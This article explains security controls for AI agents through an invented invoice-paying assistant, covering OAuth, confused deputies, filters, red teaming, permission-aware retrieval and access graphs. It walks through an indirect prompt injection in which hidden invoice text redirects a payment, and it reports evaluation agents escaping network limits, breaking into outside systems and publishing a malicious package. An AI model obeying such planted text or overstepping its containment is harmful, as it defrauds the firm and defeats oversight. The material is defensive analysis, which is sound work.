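# Security controls for AI agents: permissions, identity and impersonation

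## What an AI agent may do, and in whose name

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function or service the program can call, such as one that sends mail, queries a database or makes a payment. Firms use agents to manage calendars, analyse security alerts, and write and deploy software. This work requires access to systems that belong to someone, and an agent's security depends largely on how it gets that access, how far the access extends, and in whose name it acts.

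The invented example below is used throughout. A firm runs an accounts-payable assistant, an agent that reads a shared invoice mailbox, looks up suppliers in the firm's register and prepares payments at the firm's bank. Dana, a clerk, may approve payments of up to £5,000, and her approval releases a payment the assistant has prepared. She asks the assistant to pay one invoice, for £1,840.

### The agent's loop

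The agent then works in a cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model puts the user's request, the developer's instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, the text the model works on. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program makes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. There can be hundreds of calls before the model returns a message for the user.

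For Dana's invoice, the cycle might run three times. The model first requests a mailbox search, and the program adds the email and its attachment to the prompt. Next, the model requests a look-up in the supplier register. It then requests a payment, taking the amount, account number and reference from the prompt. Finally, it tells Dana that the payment awaits her approval.

The model only produces text, and the surrounding program acts on it, so any hard limit on a tool call has to be enforced by that program, the tool, or the service behind the tool. These limits can vary within one product. For example, Codex's sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used protocol that lets agents find and call outside tools and data sources, must have their own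 safeguards.

Ordinary payment software also reads invoices and calls a bank, but a developer fixed its sequence of operations in advance, and nothing printed on an invoice can change which operation runs. According to Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, an agent works out its sequence of operations as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with observations. They identify three resulting difficulties. First, the plan is incomplete when the user hands over authority. Second, information the agent finds along the way may properly influence a decision without giving anyone permission for anything. Third, effects can outlast the conditions that justified them. For example, if the bank's acknowledgement goes missing and the assistant tries again, the firm may pay £1,840 twice.

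A request to an agent is also less explicit than a click on a button. South (2025) observes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that clicks and form entries give a clear, auditable record of what the user intended. When a user uploads a scanned invoice with a spoken command, the agent must work out both the task and how much authority comes with it.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

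Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorization decides whether that requester may take a particular action on a particular resource. If Dana signs in to the bank correctly but tries to approve £6,000, which is over Dana's limit, authentication succeeds and authorization fails. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds auditability, which it defines as the ability of all parties to check that the claims and credentials behind a decision remain unaltered.

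A credential is anything a party presents to prove who it is or what it may access, such as a password, key, certificate or token. Security writers use the word principal for any person, organisation, agent or service that can hold authority and answer for its use. Dana and the firm are both principals. In practice, the assistant is one only if somebody has given it its own identity.

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use without proving ownership. If the assistant writes such a token into a log file, anyone who can read the log can use the token until it expires.

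Least privilege is the rule that a principal gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The access Dana's request needs is hard to specify in advance. The request seems to involve one email, one supplier record and one payment, but the assistant has to search the mailbox to find the invoice, and it may discover halfway through that the supplier is listed in the register under another name. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions at deployment.

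A grant is authority that a person gives an agent for a task, under stated limits. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of one sensitive action, or of a wider grant. Zhou and Zhang insist that the presence of a tool implies neither. For example, the assistant's access to the payment tool shows only that a payment is technically possible.

### An ordinary OAuth grant

The crudest way to connect the assistant to the bank would be to give it Dana's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, set out what is wrong with that. The program must store the password, usually in readable form; it gains far more access than it needs; and Dana can shut it out only by changing the password, which shuts out every other program that relies on it. OAuth, the standard family by which a user lets one program use another service through a limited token, exists to avoid this.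 Its successor, version 2.1, is still a draft in October 2026. In that draft Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, describe a flow of seven steps, which condense to five:

1. The assistant directs Dana's browser to the bank's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, with a request for particular kinds of access.
2. Dana signs in there and approves the request. Her password never passes through the assistant.
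3. The authorization server returns a temporary code by way of the browser. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token, authenticating itself if it has credentials of its own.
4. The assistant sends the token to the bank's payment service along with its request.
5. The payment service checks the token and, if it is valid and covers the request, prepares the payment.

The token carries a scope, a label for the kinds of action it allows. A token with a read-only scope cannot change anything. OAuth defines no scope values and leaves them to whoever runs the authorization server, so a bank could in principle offer very precise ones. But according to Zhou and Zhang, the standard scopes in current agent protocols are coarse. A scope such as "prepare payments" does not specify the amount of £1,840 or the name of the supplier.

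The timing of a permission matters as much as its precision. According to Hardt and colleagues, the authorization server can simplify matters by evaluating policy once, when it creates the token, so that the payment service only has to validate the token. This is sensible for a calendar program that does the same thing every day. But Dana consents and the bank makes its policy decision before the assistant's model has opened the invoice, and every choice that matters comes afterwards. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the assistant obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Dana's consent to pay one invoice may then remain usable for months.

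OAuth is still a reasonable foundation. It keeps the password away from the agent, can limit what the agent has access to, and lets Dana withdraw that access without disturbing anything else. But an ordinary grant only establishes that a client has valid permission for a class of actions, not that a given payment is the one Dana asked for.

### The confused deputy

Programs misused legitimate permissions long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts a story he calls nearly true from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that turns source code into code a machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The staff also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they gave the compiler permission to write in SYSX,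 where it kept a statistics file. SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Every check worked as intended. The user supplied a file name and the compiler used its own authority to open the file, but the system never determined whose authority should apply. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler acted for both the user and the company and had no way to indicate which of them it was opening a given file for. A confused deputy, as his paper defined it for the field, is a trusted program that someone without its authority induces to use that authority for them. He also points out that the code for debugging output was correct when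 it was written and became dangerous later, when the compiler received an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. The same can happen when someone connects one more tool to an agent that already works.

Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for BILL could not direct output there.

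Suppose an attacker emails the firm a doctored copy of the £1,840 invoice. The attacker has added small white text stating that the supplier has changed banks, and that any system processing the document should use the new account number and skip the supplier register. The program appends this text to the prompt like any other tool result. If the model follows it, the assistant prepares a payment to the attacker, who could only send an email, using the assistant's own access to the bank. The token is genuine, its scope covers the action, and the amount is within Dana's limit. She sees the supplier and the sum she expected, so she may well approve the payment.

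This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Security writers call it indirect when, as here, the attacker plants the text in a document rather than dealing with the system directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. In SQL injection, an older attack, a database runs hostile input as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat input as data whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent separation between data and instructions, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can mark passages as data, train models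 to give instructions priority, and filter out some attempts, but David C argues that all such measures try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He bases this on how models work, not on measurements, and says only that injection "may never be totally mitigated". But even if models become much harder to fool, as long as some attacks succeed, a firm should assume that an attack could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. Hardy's remedy limits that damage. If the assistant had held authority to pay £1,840 only to the account in the supplier register, the bank would have refused the payment even if the model had followed the planted line.

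The fraud is hard to detect afterwards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a similar confused-deputy scenario. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the guidance jointly with the Centre and four other agencies on 1 May. TechInformed reported that the action runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs may look legitimate.

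### Four kinds of impersonation

The doctored invoice works without anyone pretending to be Dana. Impersonation, in which one party passes for another, is a separate problem. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that the same agencies' guidance lists identity spoofing and agent impersonation among the risks of badly managed privileges. Impersonation covers four situations that differ in who is misled, and a control against one may not prevent the others.

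An agent can impersonate its user even when everyone involved has consented. If the assistant signs in to the bank with Dana's login, the bank's records show only Dana. South reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, and that this leaves gaps in accountability. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the records don't show whether Dana or the assistant entered the account number. The login also gives the assistant all of Dana's authority, so an assistant whose job is to prepare payments can also approve them, up to £5,000 each. This removes the human check without anyone having decided to remove it. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent acts for Dana under its own name, with tokens that can identify both of them.

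An outsider can also pose as Dana to the assistant, for example by sending the shared mailbox a message signed with her name that asks for an urgent payment before noon. The bank may know exactly which agent is calling and for whom, but the payment will still be fraudulent because the outsider deceived the assistant before it made any request. An email signature is just text, so unless the firm gives the assistant a way to authenticate the people who instruct it, a message from Dana reaches the model in the same form as a message about her.

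The tool an agent calls can also be an impostor. An attacker might offer a supplier look-up service under the same name as the one the firm uses, and return account numbers the attacker has chosen. Agents that deal with other agents face the same risk. South and colleagues imagine a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a patient's claim. Unless the two agents authenticate each other, a malicious agent could pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims, and the insurer's agent might reject honest claims because it can't tell the difference.

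Websites, finally, have to judge who or what is visiting. A program may pass for a person, or for the agent of a well-known company whose traffic the site welcomes. Many sites try to exclude bots by the "user-agent" label sent with each request, but the visiting program writes that label and can write anything. Agents that operate a browser make this harder because they use the pages built for people and so, as South notes, bypass the authorization controls built for programs. Blocking all automated visitors would shut out agents acting for people who cannot use a site themselves or would rather not. A supplier whose portal holds the firm's invoices may want to admit the assistant and keep out a thief's script that has Dana's stolen password, but if both use an ordinary browser under her login, the portal has little information to distinguish them.

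## What security tools for language models and their data cover

A firm securing the accounts-payable assistant can choose from six types of product. Some filter prompts and outputs, attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, or scan models and software packages. Others find sensitive data and stop it from leaving the firm, limit document search to what a reader may open, or list and relay the firm's AI traffic. Most examine text, files or data, but the fraud in the shared invoice mailbox depends on who may pay whom. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, agents raise security problems that "model-only" guardrails cannot yet fully solve.

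### OWASP's two lists of risks

OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of software risks that security teams use to set priorities, including one for applications built on language models and another for agents. OWASP (2026) released the current language-model list in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. The remaining seven are, in order, supply-chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled use of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden instructions, flaws in the indexes behind document search, and careless handling of model output.

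Most of these risks concern a model's inputs, its outputs or the origin of its parts. Excessive agency, by contrast, means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. It has risen from sixth place in the 2025 edition, as listed in HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, calls it the risk on which expert judgment and incident records agree most clearly. The evidence for ranking prompt injection first is thinner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few cases have been recorded. The true number may be higher, because successful injections can be hard to spot afterwards.

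The agent list first appeared in December 2025, when Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced its ten entries. Five of them resemble risks on the language-model list, with tools attached: goal hijack, tool misuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, and the poisoning of memory and context. The other five have no close counterpart there:

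- **Identity and privilege abuse.** Agents reuse, escalate or leak access they have inherited, as TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it.
- **Insecure communication between agents.** Forged messages misdirect a group of agents.
- **Cascading failures.** One false signal spreads through a chain of automated steps and does more damage at each.
- **Exploitation of human trust.** A polished explanation leads a person to approve something harmful.
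- **Rogue agents.** An agent conceals what it does or acts on aims of its own.

Dana's firm faces at least the first and fourth of these whenever the assistant prepares a payment for her to approve. The list helps the firm notice such gaps but not close them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the list offers mitigation guidelines but defines no identity protocol and prescribes no authorization controls that a developer could implement directly.

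### Prompt and output filters

A filter reads text entering or leaving a model and passes, blocks or rewrites it. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes several widely used filters. Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of compact classifiers that look for attacks before the model runs. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails applies a developer's content rules and checks for sensitive information in both prompts and outputs. NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails lets developers specify which topics and behaviours they allow. Azure AI Prompt Shields looks for injected instructions in both user prompts and documents.

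Filters work well when the text itself is harmful. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a filter vendor, tested 33 filtering systems from 17 developers. The best specialised filter for harmful requests caught 94.9% of them and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. The doctored invoice, however, contains nothing harmful in this sense, because it is a polite business document with a change of bank details.

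Waibl and colleagues tested how well systems detect prompt injection, running each one once on 2,228 prompts from two public collections, 1,766 of them harmless. Averaged over the two collections, Lakera Guard, a commercial service, caught 95.6% of the injections and wrongly flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts. PIGuard, which a firm can run on its own machines, caught 92.1% and wrongly flagged 0.3%. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught about 58% and raised almost no false alarms. General-purpose models acting as judges caught at most 69.2%, but the researchers had asked them to look for harm rather than injection, which may have lowered their detection rate.

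Waibl and colleagues caution that these results come from tests with no agents and no real traffic. An agent's model mostly reads what tools return, such as database records, search results and confirmations. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran detectors on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, and the ranking changed. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs and ProtectAI v2, another detector, flagged 30.1%, while the two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged 0.6% and 0.0%. A task usually involves several outputs, and an alarm on any of them can stop it, so PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of tasks and ProtectAI v2 69.1%.

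The type of text seems to explain the difference. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of tool outputs on a second agent benchmark, τ-bench, where tools return structured data. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, but their results on ordinary text did not predict this. A buyer therefore learns little about false alarms on agent tool outputs from a vendor's figure for web pages or chat.

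Suppose the mailbox receives 1,000 invoices a month and one is doctored. At the rates in *BELLS-O*, Lakera Guard would probably catch it but also flag about 144 genuine invoices, while PIGuard would flag about three genuine ones. PIGuard's number would rise to about 295 if the invoices reached it in a form it treated like AgentDojo's tool outputs. Somebody in accounts would have to check every flagged invoice, and would probably soon stop checking carefully.

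Vendors' own figures can look much better than the 14.4% false-alarm rate in *BELLS-O*. Lakera advertises a rate of 0.1–0.2%, which *Gate AI* (2026), from a competitor, traces to an internal benchmark run with the product's adaptive calibration. Both figures may be accurate, because the tests used different text and settings. The sensible test for a buyer is to run the product on a few weeks of the firm's own tool outputs and count the alarms per completed task.

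A filter that stops most attacks can also stop the agent from doing its work. *ActGuard* (2026) tested filters on the AgentDyn benchmark with GPT-4o mini, an older and small model. Without a defence, 51.07% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 46.67% of its tasks when not under attack. PIGuard and ProtectAI each cut the attack success rate to 1.43%, but task completion fell to 16.67% with PIGuard and 1.67% with ProtectAI. An agent that can complete so few tasks is also less able to carry out an attacker's instructions. *ActGuard* proposes a rival defence, so its authors had an interest in making the older filters look bad, but the false alarms reported in *Passing the Test You Trained On* support the same conclusion.

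*CausalArmor* (2026) adds that trained classifiers perform poorly on phrasing, subjects and tool formats unlike those in their training data. Filters are also less effective against attackers who adapt to them.

Some newer filters compare a tool's output with the user's request. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one in which a second model receives the user's task, marked as trusted, together with the output of a tool call. This model removes any injected instruction unrelated to the task and returns the rest in the original format. The filter could catch an instruction in an invoice to forward the mailbox to a stranger. It is less suited to the doctored £1,840 invoice, because a change of account number is relevant to paying the supplier, and honest suppliers also change banks. A filter might notice the white text or the request to skip the supplier register, but it cannot look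 up who owns the new account.

### Attack testing before release

Attack testing, often called red teaming, means trying to make a system misbehave before attackers do. Testers feed it hostile prompts or documents, record what it does, and fix the weaknesses they find. Some of the best-known test sets examine only the model. According to Waibl and colleagues, JailbreakBench and HarmBench measure whether a model refuses unsafe requests, and their prompts were not designed to grade a separate filter.

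A test result for the model alone is weak evidence about the security of the agent built on it. In *ActGuard*'s undefended runs with GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded 80% of the time in the benchmark's daily-life tasks, 41.11% in its GitHub tasks and 28.89% in its shopping tasks. The model was the same, but the tasks, tools and opportunities for attack differed, so a firm that wants to know how vulnerable its agent is when handling invoices needs to test it with invoices, a payment tool and a supplier register.

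Testing is the only family of tools that could examine the whole fraud in advance. Dana's firm could send 100 doctored invoices to a copy of the assistant and count how often it prepares a payment to the wrong account. If it did so three times, the firm would know the danger is real and might change the assistant's instructions or choose another model. But the test does not run when the real invoice arrives, and it covers only the tools and permissions the assistant had on the day of the test. If someone later lets the assistant edit the supplier register, the old result no longer applies to the system in use.

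Tests of AI agents also need containment. OWASP's roundup of incidents disclosed in the third quarter of 2026, as reported by SC Media, includes two evaluations in which agents reached outside systems. In July, agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped network restrictions and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. In the other case, an evaluation agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 followed setup instructions that named a nonexistent software package. The agent published a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python software, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. OWASP concluded that restrictions written into prompts cannot reliably contain agents, and recommended stronger network isolation, narrower credentials, controls on publishing software and monitoring of agents' actions.

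### Scanning models and packages

Software teams already scan their code and the packages it depends on for known flaws and malware. AI scanners also check other components. According to SC Media, OWASP counts third-party models, training data, model files and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) as part of the supply chain, because an attacker could poison them, tamper with them or replace them with malicious copies.

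A scan checks whether a component matches something known to be bad or breaks a rule about where components may come from. It is worth running before anyone installs the assistant. In the PyPI case, however, a security scanner installed the malicious package, which exposed credentials that the agent then used to enter a security vendor's infrastructure. A scanner that opens or runs suspect code needs isolation and should hold as few credentials as possible.

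Scanners also run before an agent acts, so they cannot judge its actions. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* says that traditional code and package scanners cannot inspect an agent's prompts, tools, memory or messages to other agents. Cycode sells security products and benefits from this claim, but it follows from what these scanners read. Every package in the assistant may be clean when it opens the doctored invoice. An ordinary virus scan would also pass the invoice, because it contains no malware.

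### Data discovery and data-loss prevention

Data discovery tools search a firm's files, mailboxes and databases for sensitive material, such as payment details or health records, and label it. Data-loss prevention (DLP) tools look for such material leaving the firm and can block or redact it. According to *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a Microsoft position paper (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), DLP tools rely on pattern matching or rule-based classification. These methods can catch a card number in an email to an outside address.

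Data loss prevention (DLP) tools have much more difficulty with text that a model has rewritten. According to Bhatt and colleagues, a DLP tool cannot tell whether a model's answer draws on material the recipient is not allowed to read, because it does not track information from the source to the answer. In their example, an outsider, Bob, emails Alice and asks her to suggest a day for a meeting. A hidden instruction tells Alice's assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. The revenue is $7 million, so the assistant drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Pattern matching would not recognize the date as a revenue figure, and Alice sends the reply because it looks ordinary to her.

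In the doctored invoice example, data discovery would correctly label the mailbox as a store of payment details, and DLP might stop the assistant from emailing invoices to a stranger. Neither would stop the fraud, which moves money rather than leaking confidential data. The assistant sends an account number and an amount to the firm's own bank, as it does for every payment, so a DLP rule that blocked this message would also block legitimate payments.

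### Retrieval that respects permissions

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a document store and adds what it finds to the prompt before the model answers. A simple version selects documents by relevance alone, while permission-aware retrieval also checks whether the person asking may open each one. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI inside firms, would add a check on whether the user, agent or workflow may use the document for the stated purpose. The system would record the query, the identity, the decision and the reason for it, and the exact version of each source.

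The permission check belongs in the retrieval program, not in an instruction to the model. In its 2026 list, OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden instructions and not to rely on them as the only authorization control, SC Media reports. A low leak rate may also have little to do with permissions. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether memory assistants withhold an owner's protected facts from people who should not receive them. The prompt did not state a rule for each fact. The assistants leaked nothing in 4,202 of the 5,475 cases where they should have withheld information. They often looked safe only because they had failed to retain or find the fact, so an assistant with a better memory could leak more.

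Even a correct permission check can fail when several people read the answer. Suppose Dana shares a channel with Sam from the warehouse and Priya, a contractor. Dana asks the assistant there why a supplier's deliveries have slowed. The search finds eight relevant documents, including a memo about the firm's plan to drop the supplier. Of the three, only Dana may open the memo.

| Reader | Documents the reader may open |
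|---|---|
| Dana | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Sam | 1, 2, 3, 7 |
| Priya | 2, 3, 4, 8 |
| All three | 2, 3 |

The retrieval program checks Dana's rights, correctly removes documents 7 and 8, and gives the model the other six. The model writes a good answer that mentions the plan, and the assistant posts it to the channel. Sam can now learn the contents of documents 4, 5 and 6, and Priya those of 1, 5 and 6. This happened without anyone bypassing a check, because the program checked only Dana's rights even though all three people received the answer.

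The fix is to use only documents that everyone who will receive the answer may open. If A(x) is the set of documents that person x may open, the permitted set is the intersection

A(Dana) ∩ A(Sam) ∩ A(Priya) = {2, 3}.

Bhatt and colleagues propose this rule for all participants in an exchange, including people copied into an email and everyone who can read a shared document. The program has to apply it before the model receives the documents, because it is hard to tell afterwards which sentence came from which source. The rule also defeats the hidden instruction in Bob's email. Bob is not allowed to open the revenue document, so the assistant never reads it while drafting a reply to him.

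The rule can make an assistant nearly useless. In a channel of 40 people, there may be no document that everyone can read, and an outside supplier may have access to almost none of the firm's files. Bhatt and colleagues let the user explicitly consent to sharing a document when she reviews each draft, and leave it out if she doesn't. Alternatively, the assistant could answer Dana privately from all six documents and post a shorter answer from documents 2 and 3. The firm must also decide what happens when someone joins the channel later, since that person may be able to scroll back to an answer the assistant wrote for a smaller group. The rule also depends on accurate access lists, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that these can be wrong.

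Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a firm's own documents, requires stricter access rules. The trained model can paraphrase restricted material without copying it, and the firm can't filter out individual documents when a particular user asks a question. Bhatt and colleagues would therefore give such a model only to people who may open every document in its training set. A model for the whole firm could then be trained only on documents that everyone there may open, so giving more people access can mean training on fewer documents. Microsoft offers a version of this approach in Copilot Tuning.

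Access lists do not prevent every leak from a search system. Such systems usually store documents as vectors, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. According to SC Media, OWASP warns that when several customers share a system, an attacker may be able to infer information about another customer's documents even with authentication in place.

Retrieval-only systems also fall outside NIST's planned project, the US government's main effort on agent identity. Booth and colleagues exclude them, along with systems that use only a model and its training data. The project covers systems that gather further context according to their instructions, process the results and may then act. This includes Dana's assistant but not a plain document search assistant with the same channel leak. However, Booth and colleagues ask how to decide whether users may see a response that an agent has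 assembled from several sources, so NIST's eventual guidance may still help with shared answers.

None of this stops the doctored invoice. Dana may read the shared mailbox, and the assistant may read it on her behalf, so the permission check correctly lets the invoice through. Being allowed to read the invoice doesn't mean that its contents are true or that the assistant may pay the account it names.

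### Inventories and gateways

An inventory lists the agents, models and tools a firm uses, with an owner and a policy for each. A gateway is a server that relays traffic between agents, models and tools, and can record or refuse it. Inventories and gateways come closest to controlling actions, and the products now do more than read text. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* says that its Prisma AIRS product continuously monitors which tools agents use, what data they access and how their permissions change, and that it can inspect retrieved data and tool schemas (the descriptions that tell a model what a tool does) for signs of poisoning. These are the company's own claims and come without test results.

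In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, to extend its guidance towards enforcement while an agent runs. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's language-model list, said in the announcement that people securing AI must assume it will sometimes fail or be fooled, and must put enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

A gateway can only check the identity that a request carries. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed governance products from Saviynt, RadiantOne and Astrix, which find non-human accounts, connect scattered records of them, score their risks or attach policies. They concluded that these products provide visibility but assume that a trustworthy identity already exists. If the assistant and two other programs share one key, their requests appear to the gateway to come from one caller. If the assistant uses Dana's login,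 the gateway may record her as the caller. NIST notes that running agents under a local user account on employees' own computers creates the same confusion and also makes a central register of agents difficult to maintain.

When the assistant acts on the doctored invoice, a gateway can record the call to the payment tool, including the £1,840 amount and the attacker's account number. By default it would still relay the call, because the tool is on the approved list and the amount is ordinary. A rule that compared the account number with the supplier register would stop the payment, but somebody has to write that rule and connect the gateway to the register.

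The table compares the six families on the questions a payment service would need to answer about a live request. "Partly" means the answer depends on the conditions given.

| Tool family | Which agent? | For whom? | On which resource? | For this task? | To which recipient? | Is the other party genuine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output filters | No | No | No | Partly, if the filter also receives the user's request | No | No |
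| Attack testing before release | No | No | No | No, though tests can show how often an agent strays | No, though tests can include wrong recipients | No, though tests can include impostors |
| Model and package scanning | No | No | No | No | No | Partly, for the origin of software but not for a running service |
| Data discovery and DLP | No | Partly, if rules use the account name | Partly, for data it has labelled | No | Partly, if rules separate inside from outside addresses | No |
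| Permission-aware retrieval | Partly, if the agent has its own identity | Yes, if the system has authenticated the user | Yes, for reading documents | Partly, if it also checks purpose | Partly, if it checks every recipient's rights | No |
| Inventories and gateways | Partly, if the agent is registered and has its own credential | Partly, if the request identifies the user | Partly, if the request names the resource | Partly, if someone has written rules for the task | Partly, if rules check the recipient in the tool call | Partly, if the gateway authenticates the services it calls |

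## Working out what an agent can reach

Before Dana's firm can limit the assistant, it has to know what the assistant can already do. The list of permissions the firm granted may not show everything, because one permission may let the assistant read a file that contains a password for another system. Effective access is everything an agent can reach, including through secrets and other agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) calls this effective authority and defines it as the set of operation–resource pairs that an agent can bring about at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. Reading the supplier register is one such pair, and changing it is another.

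### The inventory in five steps

1. List every agent, with a named owner and everything that can start it.
2. List every credential the agent holds or can read, with what it allows and when it expires.
3. Follow each credential to the services, files and other agents it opens. Note any further credentials there, and continue until nothing new turns up.
4. Compare the result with what the agent's task needs.
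5. Remove the difference, then repeat the third step to check that it has gone.

A trigger is whatever starts an agent, such as a person's request, a schedule, an incoming email or a webhook (a web address that another program can call to start the agent). Dana's request starts the assistant. If someone also set it to run whenever an invoice arrived by email, anyone who could email the firm could start it.

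The first step often turns up agents that nobody uses. Arrakis Security, a vendor, examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Some of the agents idle for 60 days may run once a quarter, but those idle for 180 days do not. An outsider could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, and they would still have their stored credentials. Across all the agents, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger. A firm can demand proof of who sent a trigger, but if nobody needs the agent, it is simpler to delete it and revoke its credentials. Tal Baron, who runs Arrakis, says firms seldom do this "because in most companies nobody owns it".

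Arrakis also reports that 82% of agents had at least one exposure. This figure needs more caution, because Arrakis's customers may not resemble other firms and the total depends on what counts as an exposure. Seventy percent of the agents connected to a service that Arrakis classes as sensitive, such as cloud storage or a marketing platform, and 99.4% of those had no verified data-loss prevention on the connection. These agents make up about 70% of all agents, so they probably account for most of the 82%. The figures for dormant agents and unsecured triggers are more useful, because they describe conditions a firm can check.

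For the second step, the firm has to search places where people don't usually look for passwords. Radware's *The New .env* examined instruction files, the text files that tell an agent how to work in a software project. It found database passwords and keys for model providers and payment services. In two-thirds of the projects that leaked a credential through such a file, the credential appeared nowhere else in the documentation. Arrakis found that 19% of agents had non-expiring keys or tokens in their configurations. Token Security, another vendor, found that 51% of the external actions taken by agentic chatbots relied on hard-coded credentials, according to The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026).

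Tool servers, the programs that offer tools to agents over MCP, may store credentials too. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that many obtain authorisation once and keep the credential without tying it to the caller. If Dana authorises such a server for the assistant, another agent that can call the server may be able to use her authorisation.

Some access requires no credential. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 MCP servers on the public internet and found that 380 lacked OAuth. In a wider pool of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that run system commands without requiring authentication. The firm should therefore list both the credentials an agent holds and the open services it can contact.

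### Effective access as a graph

The third step is to search a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way arrows. Each agent, file, credential and permission is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if whoever controls the first can use the second. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) models authorization in a similar way and traces delegation from a user to an agent and then to any further agents.

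Suppose the firm finds these arrows. The assistant reads a configuration file at startup to get the mail server's address. A developer who once tested a payroll report on the same machine left an HR token in that file. The assistant can also send questions to a reporting agent that prepares monthly totals.

| Starting point | What it opens |
|---|---|
| Assistant | Mailbox token, register key, bank token, configuration file, reporting agent |
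| Mailbox token | Read the invoice mailbox; send mail from it |
| Register key | Read the supplier register |
| Bank token | Prepare payments; read payment history |
| Configuration file | HR token |
| HR token | Read 400 staff records; change staff bank details |
| Reporting agent | Finance-folder key |
| Finance-folder key | Read contracts; read budgets |

The search starts at the assistant and follows every arrow. The first round reaches three credentials, the configuration file and the reporting agent. The second reaches five permissions, the HR token and the finance-folder key. The third adds two HR permissions and two finance permissions, and the fourth finds nothing new. If reach(G) is the set of points the search finds in graph G, and P is the set of all permissions, the assistant's effective access is

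E = reach(G) ∩ P, which has 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 members.

The firm's own list of grants shows only the first five permissions. Dana's task needs three: reading the mailbox, reading the register and preparing payments. If N is the set of those three, the excess is E \ N, the permissions in E that are not in N, which leaves 9 − 3 = 6.

The number of permissions an agent has is a poor guide to the harm it could do. The HR token grants only two of the nine permissions, but with it the assistant could redirect the wages of 400 people.

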